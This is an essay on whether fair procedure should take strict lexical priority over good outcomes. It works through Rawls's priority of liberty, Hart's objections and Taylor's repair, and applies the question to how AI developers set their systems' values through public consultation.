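# Should Fair Procedure Always Come Before Good Outcomes? Lexical Priority and the Choice of AI Values

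## What does it mean to rank fair procedure strictly before good outcomes?

Lexical priority is a way of ranking options on two considerations. The first decides whenever the options differ on it at all, and the second only breaks ties. The American philosopher John Rawls brought the term into political philosophy. He introduced it in section 8 of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) and used it to put equal liberty ahead of economic gain. If fair procedure has lexical priority over good outcomes, no benefit, however large, makes up for even the smallest loss of procedural fairness. Whether to rank them this way is a question for any collective decision, and lately for decisions about which values AI systems should follow and who gets to choose them.

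### Procedure, outcome and the values of AI

People judge a decision both by its results and by how it was made, and the two judgments can conflict. For example, a mayor might forge a vote count and put a new school in the best spot in town, when a fair vote would have put it next to the motorway. Outcome quality is how good or just a decision's results are, regardless of how anyone reached it. Procedural legitimacy is the rightfulness a decision has because of who made it and how.

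Some outcomes are bad whatever their origin. In *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, a paper on the foundations of democracy, Halstead (2016) points out that genocide is unjust no matter what procedure ordered it. Other outcomes are just or unjust depending only on the procedure that produced them. If two people bet £10 on a coin toss, the winner should get the money because of how the coin fell, and nobody could work out who won from the two bank balances.

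The ranking of procedure over outcomes concerns legitimacy in the sense most philosophers use, in which a government is legitimate if it has the right to rule, or at least if some standard justifies its power. Sociologists in the tradition of Max Weber instead call a government legitimate if the people under it think it has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out both senses. Some writing on AI relies on the sociological one. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) does so openly, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could meet a full-blown legitimacy crisis if the public never accepted the authority behind it. That warning is about how people will react, which doesn't settle whether a process is fair, because people can accept a rigged process or reject a fair one.

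Instrumentalism is the view that only the quality of their results can justify political procedures. An instrumentalist who favours democracy might cite the economist Amartya Sen's observation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine, but would have to give democracy up if some other system did reliably better. Proceduralism is the view that some procedures, such as democratic ones, also matter for their own sake. One argument for it, from the philosopher Peter Singer, is that when people insist on different ways of arranging the life they share, each in effect claims to be dictator over it, and an equal vote is a fair compromise among those claims. For a proceduralist, barring women from voting wrongs them even if an all-male parliament looks after their interests perfectly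 well.

Hardly anyone thinks outcomes don't matter at all. Halstead finds that most democratic theorists either are instrumentalists or combine instrumentalism with proceduralism. Ranking procedure strictly before outcomes is also a mixed view, though a very lopsided one, because outcomes still decide between equally fair procedures.

In AI, this question arises in value-setting, the process of deciding which values, rules and priorities an AI system follows. In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude. Its competitor OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) regards such documents as the point of highest leverage in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives.

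A document that sets an AI's values can be good even if the wrong people wrote it. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the seriousness of Anthropic's text but objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a system that operates in dozens of countries, and that publishing the text did not make the team answerable to the people there. A fair procedure can also produce bad values. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so democratic agreement does not guarantee good ones. Decent results also do not excuse a closed process. In an example from *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), a hiring system might recommend applicants from every group at matching rates and still give a rejected applicant no way to correct a mistake.

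Fair procedure and good outcomes do not always conflict, however. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of roughly a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. About half of their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own version. By Abiri's account, a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. In 2025 OpenAI reported gathering input from over 1,000 people worldwide, which then went through internal reviews before the company changed its Model Spec. When a more open process also produces a better model, instrumentalists and proceduralists can recommend it for different reasons. A strict ranking affects the choice only when fair procedure and good outcomes conflict.

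### Lexical priority and the weighted view

"Lexical" is short for "lexicographical", which refers to the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baboon" because *a* comes before *b*. The *z* in "azure" doesn't change that, and adding a hundred more wouldn't either. The second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

To use the same rule on decisions, give each option two numbers, L for the consideration that comes first and W for the one that comes second, with higher numbers better in both. Then:

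(L1, W1) ranks above (L2, W2) if L1 > L2, or if L1 = L2 and W1 > W2.

When fair procedure is ranked over good outcomes, L measures how fair the procedure is and W measures how good the outcome is. W matters only when the options have exactly equal L. Rawls describes the earlier principles in such an order as having "an absolute weight, so to speak". In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith defines one moral requirement as lexically prior to another if a single violation of it is worse than any number of violations of the other. The standard example compares the life of one innocent person with any number of mild headaches.

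On a weighted view, both considerations count, and enough of one can make up for a loss of the other. Rawls illustrates this kind of view with the economist's indifference curves. Total welfare goes on the horizontal axis and equality on the vertical one, and a curve joins all the points that a person judges equally just. The curve slopes downward because a society with less equality needs more welfare to be judged equally just. Its slope at any point gives the rate at which the person would trade one for the other. This rate can vary, since it may take more and more welfare to make up for each further small loss of equality as equality runs low. Two people who accept the same pair of principles can draw quite different curves.

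A lexical ranking has no such curves because no two distinct points tie. Any difference in L decides their order, and if L is equal, any difference in W does.

Lexical order attracted Rawls because it means people don't have to weigh principles against each other. If the weights rest on intuition alone, people who disagree about them soon have no way to argue further, and Rawls thought a theory that left the weights open was only half a conception of justice. (He had separate reasons for putting liberty first.) But he conceded that lexical order seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment". It needs a first principle with limited and definite demands that a society can meet, because otherwise the second principle never applies. He also granted that in general a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct", and offered it as an approximation that may hold under special conditions.

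### The early-release case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer is about to set the values of a powerful AI system and can do it in two ways.

- **Option F** uses the full public consultation, with every comment period at its planned length. Its procedure score is 1.000, and it brings no extra welfare.
- **Option S** cuts one comment period by a day and is otherwise the same. Its procedure score is 0.999. The system comes out earlier, and the earlier release brings 1,000,000 extra healthy life-years.

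A healthy life-year is one year of good health for one person, so a million of them equals fifty more healthy years for each of 20,000 people. The million is a net figure, so it already subtracts any loss that would result if the missing day reduced public trust and slowed the system's use. The figure can also be set as high as anyone likes.

As pairs, F is (1.000, 0) and S is (0.999, 1,000,000). A procedural deficit is the amount by which a process falls short of the fair process it is compared with, so S has a procedural deficit of 0.001. Lexical priority ranks F first because 1.000 is greater than 0.999. The life-years are never compared, so F would still rank first if S had a billion of them instead of a million.

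To rank F and S, a weighted view needs an exchange rate between procedure and outcomes. For simplicity, suppose one point of procedure score is always worth k healthy life-years. F is then worth k, and S is worth 0.999k + 1,000,000. S ranks higher whenever 0.001k is less than 1,000,000, that is, whenever k is below one billion. Someone who sets k above one billion will rank F higher, as the lexical view does, but would switch to S if its benefit in life-years were large enough.

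| Extra healthy life-years under S | Lexical ranking | Weighted view, k = 100 million | Weighted view, k = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F | F |
| 1,000,000 | F | S | F |
| 100,000,000 | F | S | S |

For any finite k, the weighted view ranks S higher once the benefit exceeds 0.001k, so no choice of k reproduces the lexical ranking for every possible benefit. Giving procedure an enormous weight therefore differs from putting it strictly first, even though the two might agree over a long run of ordinary decisions. The difference matters because a person who feels strongly that AI developers should not cut corners on consultation can say that fairness comes first while holding only a weighted view with a high k.

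The procedure score is a simplification, and much of the later argument depends on it. No one can measure a consultation's fairness precisely enough to score it 0.999, and it is doubtful that losing a day of comments even belongs on the same scale as leaving out a whole country. Someone might also argue that the shorter consultation is just as fair as the longer one. The two would then tie on procedure, and the lexical ranking itself would select S on outcomes.

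### Right to rule, right action and a better world

Many people find the lexical verdict on the early-release case hard to accept. We need to know which of three claims "fair procedure comes first" expresses before we can judge whether that verdict counts against the ranking.

The claim may be about authority, meaning that procedure settles who has the right to rule. It may be about action, meaning that procedure settles what people ought to do, all things considered. Or it may be about value, meaning that fair procedure makes the world so much better that no gain in welfare could compensate for losing any of it.

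People sometimes ought to do things they have no authority to do. A person who takes a stranger's boat without permission to reach a drowning child has no right to the boat but ought to take it. Someone could likewise hold that, under option S, the developer lacked proper authority once it cut the day but should have cut it anyway. Halstead allows for a similar position in politics, where procedural reasons can leave us something to regret about using an undemocratic process even when stronger reasons favor using it.

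Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Simmons argues that having a state may be morally better than having none, while a particular state still has no right to command people who never consented to it. "Right to rule" also has more than one meaning. In the encyclopedia's weakest sense, a state has legitimate authority if it is morally justified in imposing its rule by force, which does not directly imply that anyone has a duty to obey. In the strongest sense, the state's right to rule comes with a duty, owed to the state, to obey it.

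Claims about how to act are easier to confuse with claims about value. Smith notes that some people would accept that enough headaches are worse, in total, than one death, and would still insist on the headaches, because acting morally is not always a matter of making the total as good as possible. A defender of option F could likewise say that the world is better by a million healthy life-years if the developer chooses S, but that choosing S would still wrong the people whose day of comment the developer took away. This defender need not believe that a day of comment is worth more than a million years of healthy life. Showing that S leaves the world better off does not refute the position, since its defender already agrees.

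As a guide to choosing between F and S, the strict ranking is a claim about how to act. Most arguments for democratic value-setting are primarily about who has the authority to set values. Even if a proceduralist is right that only a fair public process confers the right to set an AI system's values, that leaves open what a developer should do when a million life-years depend on one day of comment. The strict ranking requires the further premise that nobody should ever act with even slightly less than full authority, no matter how much is lost by waiting for it.

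## Why did Rawls put liberty strictly first, and was Hart right to object?

The best-known defence of a strict ranking is Rawls's argument for putting liberty first. He was ranking liberty rather than fair procedure, but the two overlap because the basic liberties, his list of protected freedoms, include the right to vote. The argument drew sharp criticism within two years, above all from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and Rawls later admitted that parts of it had failed.

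*A Theory of Justice* proposes two principles for a society's main institutions. The first gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive total system of basic liberties that all can have together. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach and they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last condition the difference principle.

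Rawls's "first priority rule" puts his two principles in lexical order. *Rawls’s Defense of the Priority of Liberty* (Taylor 2003) quotes the rule from the revised edition: "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". A legislature may limit political speech during an election if the limit keeps the election fair, because this adjusts one basic liberty to make room for another, but it may not limit speech to speed up economic growth. The rule even forbids restricting basic liberties to help the poorest, since the difference principle comes second.

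Rawls listed the basic liberties only "roughly speaking". His list, reproduced in Pomona College's teaching handout *Rawls on liberty*, covers voting and standing for office, speech and assembly, conscience and thought, freedom of the person together with the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. It leaves out some things that people call freedoms, such as the right to own a factory.

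### Four arguments from the original position

Rawls defends his principles by asking what people would agree to in the original position, an imagined meeting where they choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own class, talents, religion or aims, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls also expects them to be cautious and choose the arrangement that would leave them best off if they ended up in its worst position, a rule that economists call maximin.

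One argument starts from self-respect, which Rawls calls "perhaps the most important primary good", a primary good being something people need whatever their aims are. Even a just society will have unequal incomes, and people near the bottom may conclude that they count for less. Equal citizenship gives them a standing that doesn't depend on income. Rawls thinks people would find it humiliating to accept less than equal liberty, and that if a society traded liberties for wealth, wealth would again become the measure of a person's worth.

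Rawls's argument from liberty of conscience supposes that the parties may have religious duties. Behind the veil of ignorance, they don't know whether their faith is dominant or that of a persecuted minority. If they let the majority religion suppress others, they would be gambling with obligations that believers regard as binding. Rawls says that anyone who would take that gamble doesn't take their religious convictions seriously. He extends the reasoning to other freedoms, "although not always with the same force".

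The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that the veil could do this much. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), he considers a Catholic who replies that Catholicism is true, that its truth is among the general facts any sensible party would know, and that everyone's salvation depends on it. Arrow favoured very wide toleration, but he thought the original position turns a dispute about toleration into a dispute about facts and leaves the factual dispute unsettled.

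A further argument, which Taylor calls the Hierarchy Argument, rests on a ranking of people's interests. Besides their particular aims, free persons have what Rawls calls a "highest-order interest" in being able to form and revise their aims under free conditions. Someone raised in a strict sect may want its elders' approval above all else, but still has an interest in being able to examine the sect's teaching and leave. Liberty protects this interest, while wealth mostly helps people achieve aims they have already chosen. Liberty therefore has strict priority over wealth if being able to choose aims has strict priority over achieving them.

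In the first edition, Rawls also argued that wealth matters less as people grow better off. In passages that Pomona College reproduces, he says that further gains then meet only their "less urgent wants". Meanwhile, the obstacles to using their liberties shrink, and they care more about their spiritual and cultural interests and about having some control over the laws they live under. He concludes that past some point it becomes irrational to accept less liberty for more material means.

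The falling importance of extra wealth cannot justify ranking liberty strictly first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society is already so rich that all the wealth it could ever add would be worth at most 10 points to each person. If losing the vote takes 50 points from a person, no amount of extra wealth can make up for it. But a restriction on liberty that takes away 1 point would still be worth accepting in return for wealth worth 5. The argument can therefore rule out trading large losses of liberty for wealth, but not small ones, and lexical priority forbids both. If the value of extra wealth grows more and more slowly but has no ceiling, enough wealth could make up for even the loss of the vote.

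Rawls (1981) withdrew the argument in a note in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* because it did not fit with the hierarchy of interests he had used in the next paragraph of the book. The argument treats liberty and wealth as goods whose relative value shifts by degrees, while the hierarchy places the interest behind liberty on a higher level.

### Hart's two worst positions

Part of Hart's 1973 article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority*, concerns what the first principle protects. Rawls often wrote of "liberty" as if it were one quantity that institutions should maximise. Hart concluded that Rawls meant a set of particular liberties, and Rawls later agreed that he should have said so.

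Hart then asked how to settle conflicts between those liberties. At a public meeting, for example, a rule against interrupting takes away the freedom to interrupt but lets people use their freedom to speak. Rawls suggested choosing the scheme that gives the most extensive liberty, but Hart found that this test works only in the simplest and least significant cases. Rawls also suggested considering the rational interests of a representative equal citizen, but Hart replied that Rawls never described those interests clearly enough to settle such conflicts.

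These complaints matter for any lexical ranking. If nobody can tell which of two schemes contains more liberty, nobody can tell which ranks higher, or whether they tie and the choice should rest on the economic principle.

Hart's best-known objection is to the priority itself. He takes Rawls's own method, in which the parties compare worst positions, and applies it to the choice between having a priority rule and not having one. Pomona College quotes Hart's description of the two positions. In position A there is no priority rule, people have surrendered political liberties to become richer, and the worst-off person longs to use the lost liberties and doesn't care about the money. In position B there is a priority rule, and the worst-off person lives at the bottom of a society "just prosperous enough to bring the priority rule into operation" and would gladly give up political liberties for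 a large gain in material prosperity.

| | Society gives up political liberties for wealth | Society keeps the priority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who prizes the liberties | Position A: rich enough, but misses the liberties | Has what they want most |
| Someone who would rather have the wealth | Has what they want most | Position B: has the liberties, but stays poor |

To choose between the two societies by maximin, the parties must decide whether A or B is worse, and Hart thinks they cannot. The person in A has more money but less liberty than the person in B. Which of them is worse off depends on how strongly each wants what is missing, and the veil hides the character and strength of everyone's desires. Once it lifts, some people will prefer A and others B.

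Measuring both positions in primary goods does not help either. Liberties and income are both primary goods, so giving each position a single score requires weighting one against the other, and the parties are still trying to settle that weight. Arrow raised the same difficulty about any list with more than one primary good. The parties might want to estimate how many people have each kind of preference and choose accordingly, but in his argument for maximin, Rawls says they should not rely on such probabilities.

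A defender of Rawls might answer that A is worse because it is harder to escape. People in B can vote and campaign for higher wages, whereas people in A may have lost the means to regain their liberties. This is a good reason to be very wary of surrendering political liberties, but its force depends on how easily a society could reverse the surrender. It has little force if the surrender is small or has a reliable end date. The argument therefore supports giving liberty great weight, which a weighted view can also do.

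In a passage that Taylor quotes, Hart concedes that any rational person who understood religious faith might agree that being barred by law from practising one's religion is worse than missing a great material gain. But he is comparing a believer who loses something central with a poorer man who would give up a religious liberty that means little to him. That comparison gives no reason to think that every liberty on the list outranks every material gain for everyone who holds it.

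Hart called Rawls's way of arguing "dogmatic". Rawls had argued that any rational, self-interested person behind the veil would give priority to liberty. Since comparing worst positions doesn't support that conclusion, Hart suspected that Rawls was relying on an ideal of his own, that of a public-spirited citizen who values political activity and service to others too highly to exchange them for mere comfort. Hart considered this one of the chief ideals of liberalism, but he objected that Rawls had claimed to argue from people's interests, so a person who doesn't share the ideal still lacks a reason to accept the ranking.

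### Barry and Arrow

The political philosopher Brian Barry, also writing in 1973, called the strict ranking of liberty "outlandishly extreme". He objected to the ranking itself, so a better argument for it from the original position would not answer his objection.

Arrow reads Rawls's argument in the first edition as assuming that each individual already ranks liberty lexically above income. He calls this "clearly an empirical judgment" and leaves readers to decide how much to rely on it.

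Arrow adds that if everybody did want liberty first, utilitarians would reach the same ranking. Classical utilitarians aim to maximise the sum of everyone's satisfactions, so they would first maximise the total of people's liberties and then choose, among the arrangements that do so, the one that gives the most satisfaction from other goods. Rawls had presented the priority of liberty as a major advantage over utilitarianism, which might sacrifice the liberty of a few for the benefit of many. On Arrow's account, his theory loses that advantage if everybody wants liberty first, which is the premise he used to secure it.

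Arrow's point goes slightly too far. A utilitarian who adds up liberties could take some from one person to give more to two others, and Rawls's first principle forbids that because it demands equal liberties. But the point is sound for the ranking of liberty above wealth. If everyone wants liberty first, Rawls doesn't need a special theory to put it first. If some people don't, like Hart's person in position B, he can't get the ranking from what people want.

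### What Rawls changed in 1981

Rawls replied in a 1981 Tanner Lecture at the University of Michigan, which he later greatly expanded. He agreed with Hart that the book had two serious gaps. It had not properly explained why the parties would give the basic liberties priority, and it had given no satisfactory way of adjusting those liberties to one another. He kept the priority and repeated that the basic liberties have an "absolute weight" against reasons of public good. For instance, a society can't deny a group political liberties on the grounds that its members would use them to block policies needed for economic growth. But he set four limits on what the priority covers.

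The first limit on the priority of liberty is that it protects a list of liberties and gives no special standing to "liberty as such". Rawls wanted to keep the list short because each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential liberties and brings back the open-ended balancing that the priority was supposed to avoid. He also replaced the phrase "most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties, so a society does not have to maximise anything.

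Rawls distinguishes restricting a liberty from regulating it. Not everyone can speak at once, so free discussion needs rules of order. Rules about the time, place and means of speaking regulate speech and leave its priority intact. A ban on arguing for a particular religious or political doctrine restricts speech.

The priority also requires a society to preserve only the "central range of application" of each liberty, the part people need to develop and use their basic moral capacities. Other parts can have much less protection. Political speech, including the advocacy of revolution, is at the centre of free speech. The law may punish the defamation of private persons because such speech has no significance for judging whether society is just.

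Finally, the priority of liberty applies only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which people could establish and fully exercise the liberties if the political will existed. These conditions depend on a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its level of economic development, which Rawls says "need not be especially high". He took it as evident that the United States met these conditions.

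These limits answer much of Hart's article. The list of liberties answers his worry about treating liberty as a single quantity. The other changes give some guidance when liberties conflict, because a liberty now counts for more the more people need it to use their moral capacities. People will still disagree about which liberties are central, but that is a better question than which scheme contains more liberty. The limits also make the priority of liberty somewhat less strange, since a council can now move a march from noon to two o'clock to keep an ambulance route clear without violating it.

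They do not change the comparison of A and B. Political liberties are on the list, and a person who gives up the vote altogether gives up their central range. The requirement of favourable conditions does not help either, because Hart had already allowed for it. The person in B lives in a society just rich enough for the priority rule to apply. Rawls says that this level need not be especially high, which makes B harder to defend, because a lower threshold means this person can be poorer.

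The lecture is stricter in one respect than Hart's example requires. Rawls says liberty keeps its priority even when the people who would gain from the exchange are the same people whose liberties would shrink, and even when an overwhelming and lasting majority favours it. He holds that the basic liberties are inalienable, so an agreement to give one up has no legal force, however rational and voluntary it is. For Rawls, then, the fact that the person in B would gladly make the trade doesn't justify it.

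His reason for discounting it is the real reply to Hart. In the lecture, Rawls no longer tries to derive the priority from what any self-interested person would want. The parties now represent citizens whom he describes as free and equal because they have two "moral powers". These are the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning the ability to honour fair terms of cooperation, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. The basic liberties are the social conditions for developing and using these powers. Someone acting for such citizens has a reason to consider A worse than B, even without knowing anyone's tastes, because the person in A has lost some of the conditions that the person in B has kept.

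Rawls kept the priority rule, but he therefore conceded more to Hart than that suggests. He wrote that Hart was "quite rightly unconvinced" by the grounds given in *A Theory of Justice*, and agreed that a liberal conception of the person lies behind the priority. He denied only that this conception was the ideal of the politically active citizen. He thought most people in a large modern state would give politics a smaller place in their lives than their other freedoms, and could still have both moral powers.

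Hart was right to object to Rawls's 1971 argument. After 1981, Rawls openly rests the priority of liberty on a conception of what citizens are, so the question is whether people should accept that conception and whether it supports a strict ranking. If someone maintains that there is a rate of exchange between any two human interests, Rawls says, "then we have reached an impasse". He could only suggest showing that the whole scheme of liberties is workable and fits the deepest convictions of a democratic society. That might well persuade someone who is undecided, but a person who holds a weighted view can accept the same convictions and explain them by giving liberty a very high weight.

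### From great importance to strict priority

Taylor argues that Rawls's premises about what matters, even if accepted, do not justify strict priority. Rawls repeatedly shows that the liberties serve a very important interest and then concludes that they come lexically first. Taylor calls this the Inference Fallacy. To reach that conclusion, Rawls also needs to show that any loss of liberty, however small, sets the interest back, and that no gain of any other kind can make up for even the smallest setback.

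On Taylor's reading, the argument from self-respect does not justify giving liberty strict priority. Equal citizenship supports self-respect because nobody ranks below anybody else. A very small restriction imposed on everyone equally makes nobody a subordinate, and citizenship remains the main source of people's standing. Even if such restrictions did threaten self-respect, Rawls would still have to explain why self-respect outranks every other good, but he says only that it is perhaps the most important one.

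The lecture deals with some very small restrictions by classing them as regulation, but others don't qualify. One of Taylor's examples is a fine for advocating violent revolution or race hatred. Even if the fine is only a few pounds and applies to everyone, it penalises people for the content of what they say, and Rawls wanted the advocacy of revolution fully protected. The priority of liberty therefore rules it out however great the benefit, just as a strict ranking of procedure rules out the shorter consultation in the early-release case.

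Taylor finds the same gap in two of the grounds Rawls added in 1981. Rawls argued that putting liberty first makes a just society more stable, and that it lets citizens share in a richer common life than any of them could have alone. Both are valuable, but a small fine for inciting race hatred might also make a society more stable, and people can value stability highly without valuing it above everything else.

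The argument from conscience is stronger if it concerns which promises people can keep. The parties must not agree to principles that they might later be unable to obey. Someone who believes that giving up a form of worship means damnation could not obey a law against that worship, so the parties should rule out such a law. Taylor thinks this strongly supports the strict priority of religious liberty. It also supports strict protection of people's bodies, for example against a law that forced living people to give up their organs. Its support for freedom of speech is much weaker, because stable democracies have quite different laws on libel, obscenity and racial hatred, and their citizens manage to live with them.

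Only the Hierarchy Argument escapes the fallacy, because it gives lexical priority to the interest itself and derives the priority of the liberties from it. But Rawls did not explain why the interest in choosing one's aims should come strictly first, so the argument may just move the problem from liberties to interests. Taylor fills this gap with Immanuel Kant's account of autonomy, which Rawls endorsed elsewhere in the book. A person is autonomous to the extent that natural impulse and social accident do not determine how he or she lives. Part of autonomy is what Taylor calls rationality, the ability to stand back from one's desires and arrange them into a plan of life. People who gave up the conditions of rationality to get more of what they currently want would be sacrificing their autonomy to desires they merely happen to have.

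The basic liberties are among those conditions. People need free speech, assembly and conscience to learn about other ways of living and compare them with their own. They also need security from assault and arbitrary arrest to be able to reflect. Taylor holds that even a small restriction would threaten this highest interest, "however slightly", and that the interest's absolute priority rules out even a slight threat. Taylor admits in a note that the repair covers the civil liberties better than the political ones.

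To plan a life, people need schools, sources of information and some free time as well as liberties. Taylor therefore sets a level of wealth below which the priority of liberty doesn't yet apply, and considers three possible levels. At the lowest, a society can afford courts and police that protect the liberties, and most people respect the law. At the middle level, its citizens also have the schooling, media, public forums and leisure to form life plans in a meaningful way. At the highest, they also have the means to carry out those plans, such as professional training, start-up money for businesses and grants for artistic work.

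Taylor chooses the middle level. Insisting on liberties before people can use them to form a plan would "fetishize" them, so a poorer society may set them aside for a time if that is the best way to reach the middle level. Waiting for the highest level would sacrifice the liberties to help people carry out their plans. Taylor rules this out because forming plans comes before carrying them out.

This threshold makes Hart's position B easier to accept. The worst-off person under the rule may still want to trade liberty for material gain, but is no longer destitute. That person now has an education, access to information and time to think, which is much more than a level of development that "need not be especially high" would guarantee.

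The threshold also exposes a weakness in Taylor's repair. Taylor says that once a society reaches the middle level, it can fully satisfy people's interest in rationality. If so, a trivial restriction on speech might leave that interest fully satisfied too, since a person can form and revise a plan of life in a country that imposes small fines for racial abuse. If instead the interest is never fully satisfied and every slight restriction sets it back, then another year of schooling should advance it, and society would have to weigh schooling against liberty even above the threshold. To avoid both results, Taylor needs the last small portion of every liberty to be necessary for rationality while the last small portion of schooling is not. Taylor's argument does not establish this difference.

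The repair also limits who can accept the ranking. In his later work, Rawls wanted principles of justice that citizens with very different moral and religious outlooks could all endorse. Few utilitarians would agree that the capacity to plan a life comes strictly before the satisfaction of desire, so Taylor concludes that strict priority would be only one of several positions among reasonable citizens. A reply to Taylor, *The Priority of Liberty*, disputes this conclusion and defends a basis for the ranking that its subtitle calls "Political not Kantian".

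Taylor does think utilitarians might vote for a constitution that forbids any violation of the basic liberties. They might fear that legislatures would otherwise weaken the liberties one exception at a time, and accept a rigid rule as the second-best protection. In practice, such a constitution would work like a lexical ranking. But the utilitarians who voted for it would still hold a weighted view, and would support it only as long as it prevented more harm than it caused.

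## Does the argument for liberty carry over to political procedure?

Rawls argued for putting liberty first, but putting fair procedure first needs its own argument unless his reasons also apply to how people make collective decisions. Some of them might, because his list of basic liberties includes the right to vote. But his strongest reasons for protecting freedom of conscience are much weaker for the right to vote, and a fair process involves more than voting.

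### The vote on Rawls's list

Rawls does not let a society deny the political liberties for the sake of economic growth, but he does not treat self-government as supreme. In the preface to his 1981 lecture, he contrasts his view with that of the American free-speech philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who often seemed to let self-government override everything else. Rawls counts self-government as "one important value among others" and gives priority to the basic liberties as a whole.

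Rawls also allows that the vote may matter mainly for what it protects. Liberals in one tradition, which he illustrates with Benjamin Constant's 1819 essay, value private freedoms such as conscience above the freedom to take part in government. On that view, the role of the political liberties is "perhaps largely instrumental". Rawls thinks they could still keep their priority if they are essential means of securing the other liberties in a modern state. But this reason for the priority depends on voting's results, so someone who ranks fair procedure first for its own sake needs a different one.

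Rawls asks for more than a formal right to vote. He wants society to guarantee the "fair value" of the political liberties, which means roughly that people with similar ability and motivation should have similar chances of political influence, whatever their wealth. This comes closer to a demand for fair procedure than anything else in his theory. But according to *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020), Rawls never clearly stated why the parties in the original position would adopt this guarantee.

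The political liberties he describes are also rights that citizens hold within a state. A company that sets an AI system's values without consulting anyone may be acting unfairly, but it doesn't take away anyone's vote.

### Is voting necessary to the other liberties?

Taylor's repaired argument gives priority to people's interest in planning their lives, and so to the liberties they need for it. The vote does not seem to be one of these, since a person can give up a religion or change careers without voting. In a footnote to the 2003 article, Taylor considers an indirect argument that the vote is necessary for planning one's life because it is necessary for keeping the civil liberties, which are themselves necessary for such planning. Taylor does not find this compelling, because the vote may do much to protect the other liberties without being necessary to them. Taylor calls the argument's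 apparent failure to cover the vote "a notable and perhaps troubling failure, if true".

The argument works only if the safeguard is necessary, because one that merely helps can have substitutes. If courts or a free press can make up for a small loss of voting power, people can accept the loss and still protect the interest that comes first.

In a 2014 chapter, *The Priority of Liberty*, Taylor imagines giving the vote in each election to a randomly chosen 10 percent of the population, which saves everyone else the time voting takes. The sample has much the same interests as the whole population, so politicians have little more reason than before to attack anyone's civil liberties. If protection of those liberties did weaken, society could spend some of the savings on lawyers for people without a vote. The indirect argument therefore cannot rule this scheme out.

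The lottery also shows a difference between political liberty and fair procedure. Halstead calls a procedure democratic if it gives everyone equal influence, or equal opportunities for influence. Everyone in the lottery has the same chance of being chosen, so a ranking that puts fair procedure first might permit it. Rawls's list seems to forbid the lottery, because it takes the vote from nine people in ten.

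In the same chapter, Taylor proposes a more direct defence of the political liberties, based on the capacity for a sense of justice. Citizens exercise this capacity when they help to make fair laws for everyone, so political liberty is partly an institutional form of that capacity. But this defence conflicts with Rawls's view that the political and civil liberties have equal weight. He lets the sense of justice set absolute limits on the pursuit of personal aims, so the political liberties would outrank several of the civil ones.

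Even then, the defence doesn't show that every small loss of procedure matters more than any benefit. A person who has one day less to comment on an AI system's values can still think about what is fair and say so. Taylor also accepts in this chapter that some civil liberties allow trade-offs. For example, a modest rise in the risk of arbitrary arrest might leave people just as able to plan their lives if the state also spent more on the media. Once people have a basic minimum of security, Taylor leaves such trade-offs to later judgment. If this reasoning guarantees only a minimum of protection from arbitrary arrest, it is hard to see how it could give the last day of a consultation absolute protection.

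### Equal say and equal status

Proceduralists have a better argument, which is that an equal say is part of being treated as an equal, regardless of what the vote protects. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed it most fully. According to a review of his 2008 book *The Constitution of Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christiano argues that justice requires ordinary people to be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. People disagree about which laws do so, and nobody can settle the matter for everyone by pointing to the laws. But everyone can see whether each person has a vote, so denying someone an equal vote publicly treats that person as an inferior.

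Suppose the owners of an apartment block set the heating schedule without asking the tenants, and happen to choose the one the tenants would have chosen. The tenants are as warm as they would have been after a vote, but they can still object that the owners treated their opinions as if they didn't count.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron connects equal status with rights, and in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* he calls participation in lawmaking "the right of rights". Recognising that people have rights expresses some confidence that they can think responsibly about how their interests relate to other people's, so it would be odd to exclude them from deciding what their rights are.

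This argument explains why excluding a group wrongs its members even if their votes would never have changed a result. It is a much weaker objection to a loss that everyone shares. Under option S in the early-release case, everyone loses a day to comment, so no member of the public is ranked below another. A defender of option F might reply that the developer placed itself above the public by cutting that day. But the developer had the same power over the public when it set the length of the full consultation.

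Instrumentalists can answer that equal respect also concerns what a decision does to people. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, discusses a similar objection from the political theorist Charles Beitz, who thought that deriving majority rule from equal respect relied on "an implausibly narrow understanding" of it. A government that lets people die of a disease it could cheaply cure hardly treats them as equals just by counting their votes. Instrumentalists can also point out that many people accept judicial review without feeling degraded, even though the power to strike down laws gives a few unelected judges far more influence than other citizens.

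Waldron replies that people disagree about which outcomes show equal respect, so somebody still has to decide, and an equal vote is the respectful way to do it. This reply is strong when citizens disagree about tax rates or the limits of privacy, but weaker when a result is plainly terrible. People also disagree about which procedures are fair.

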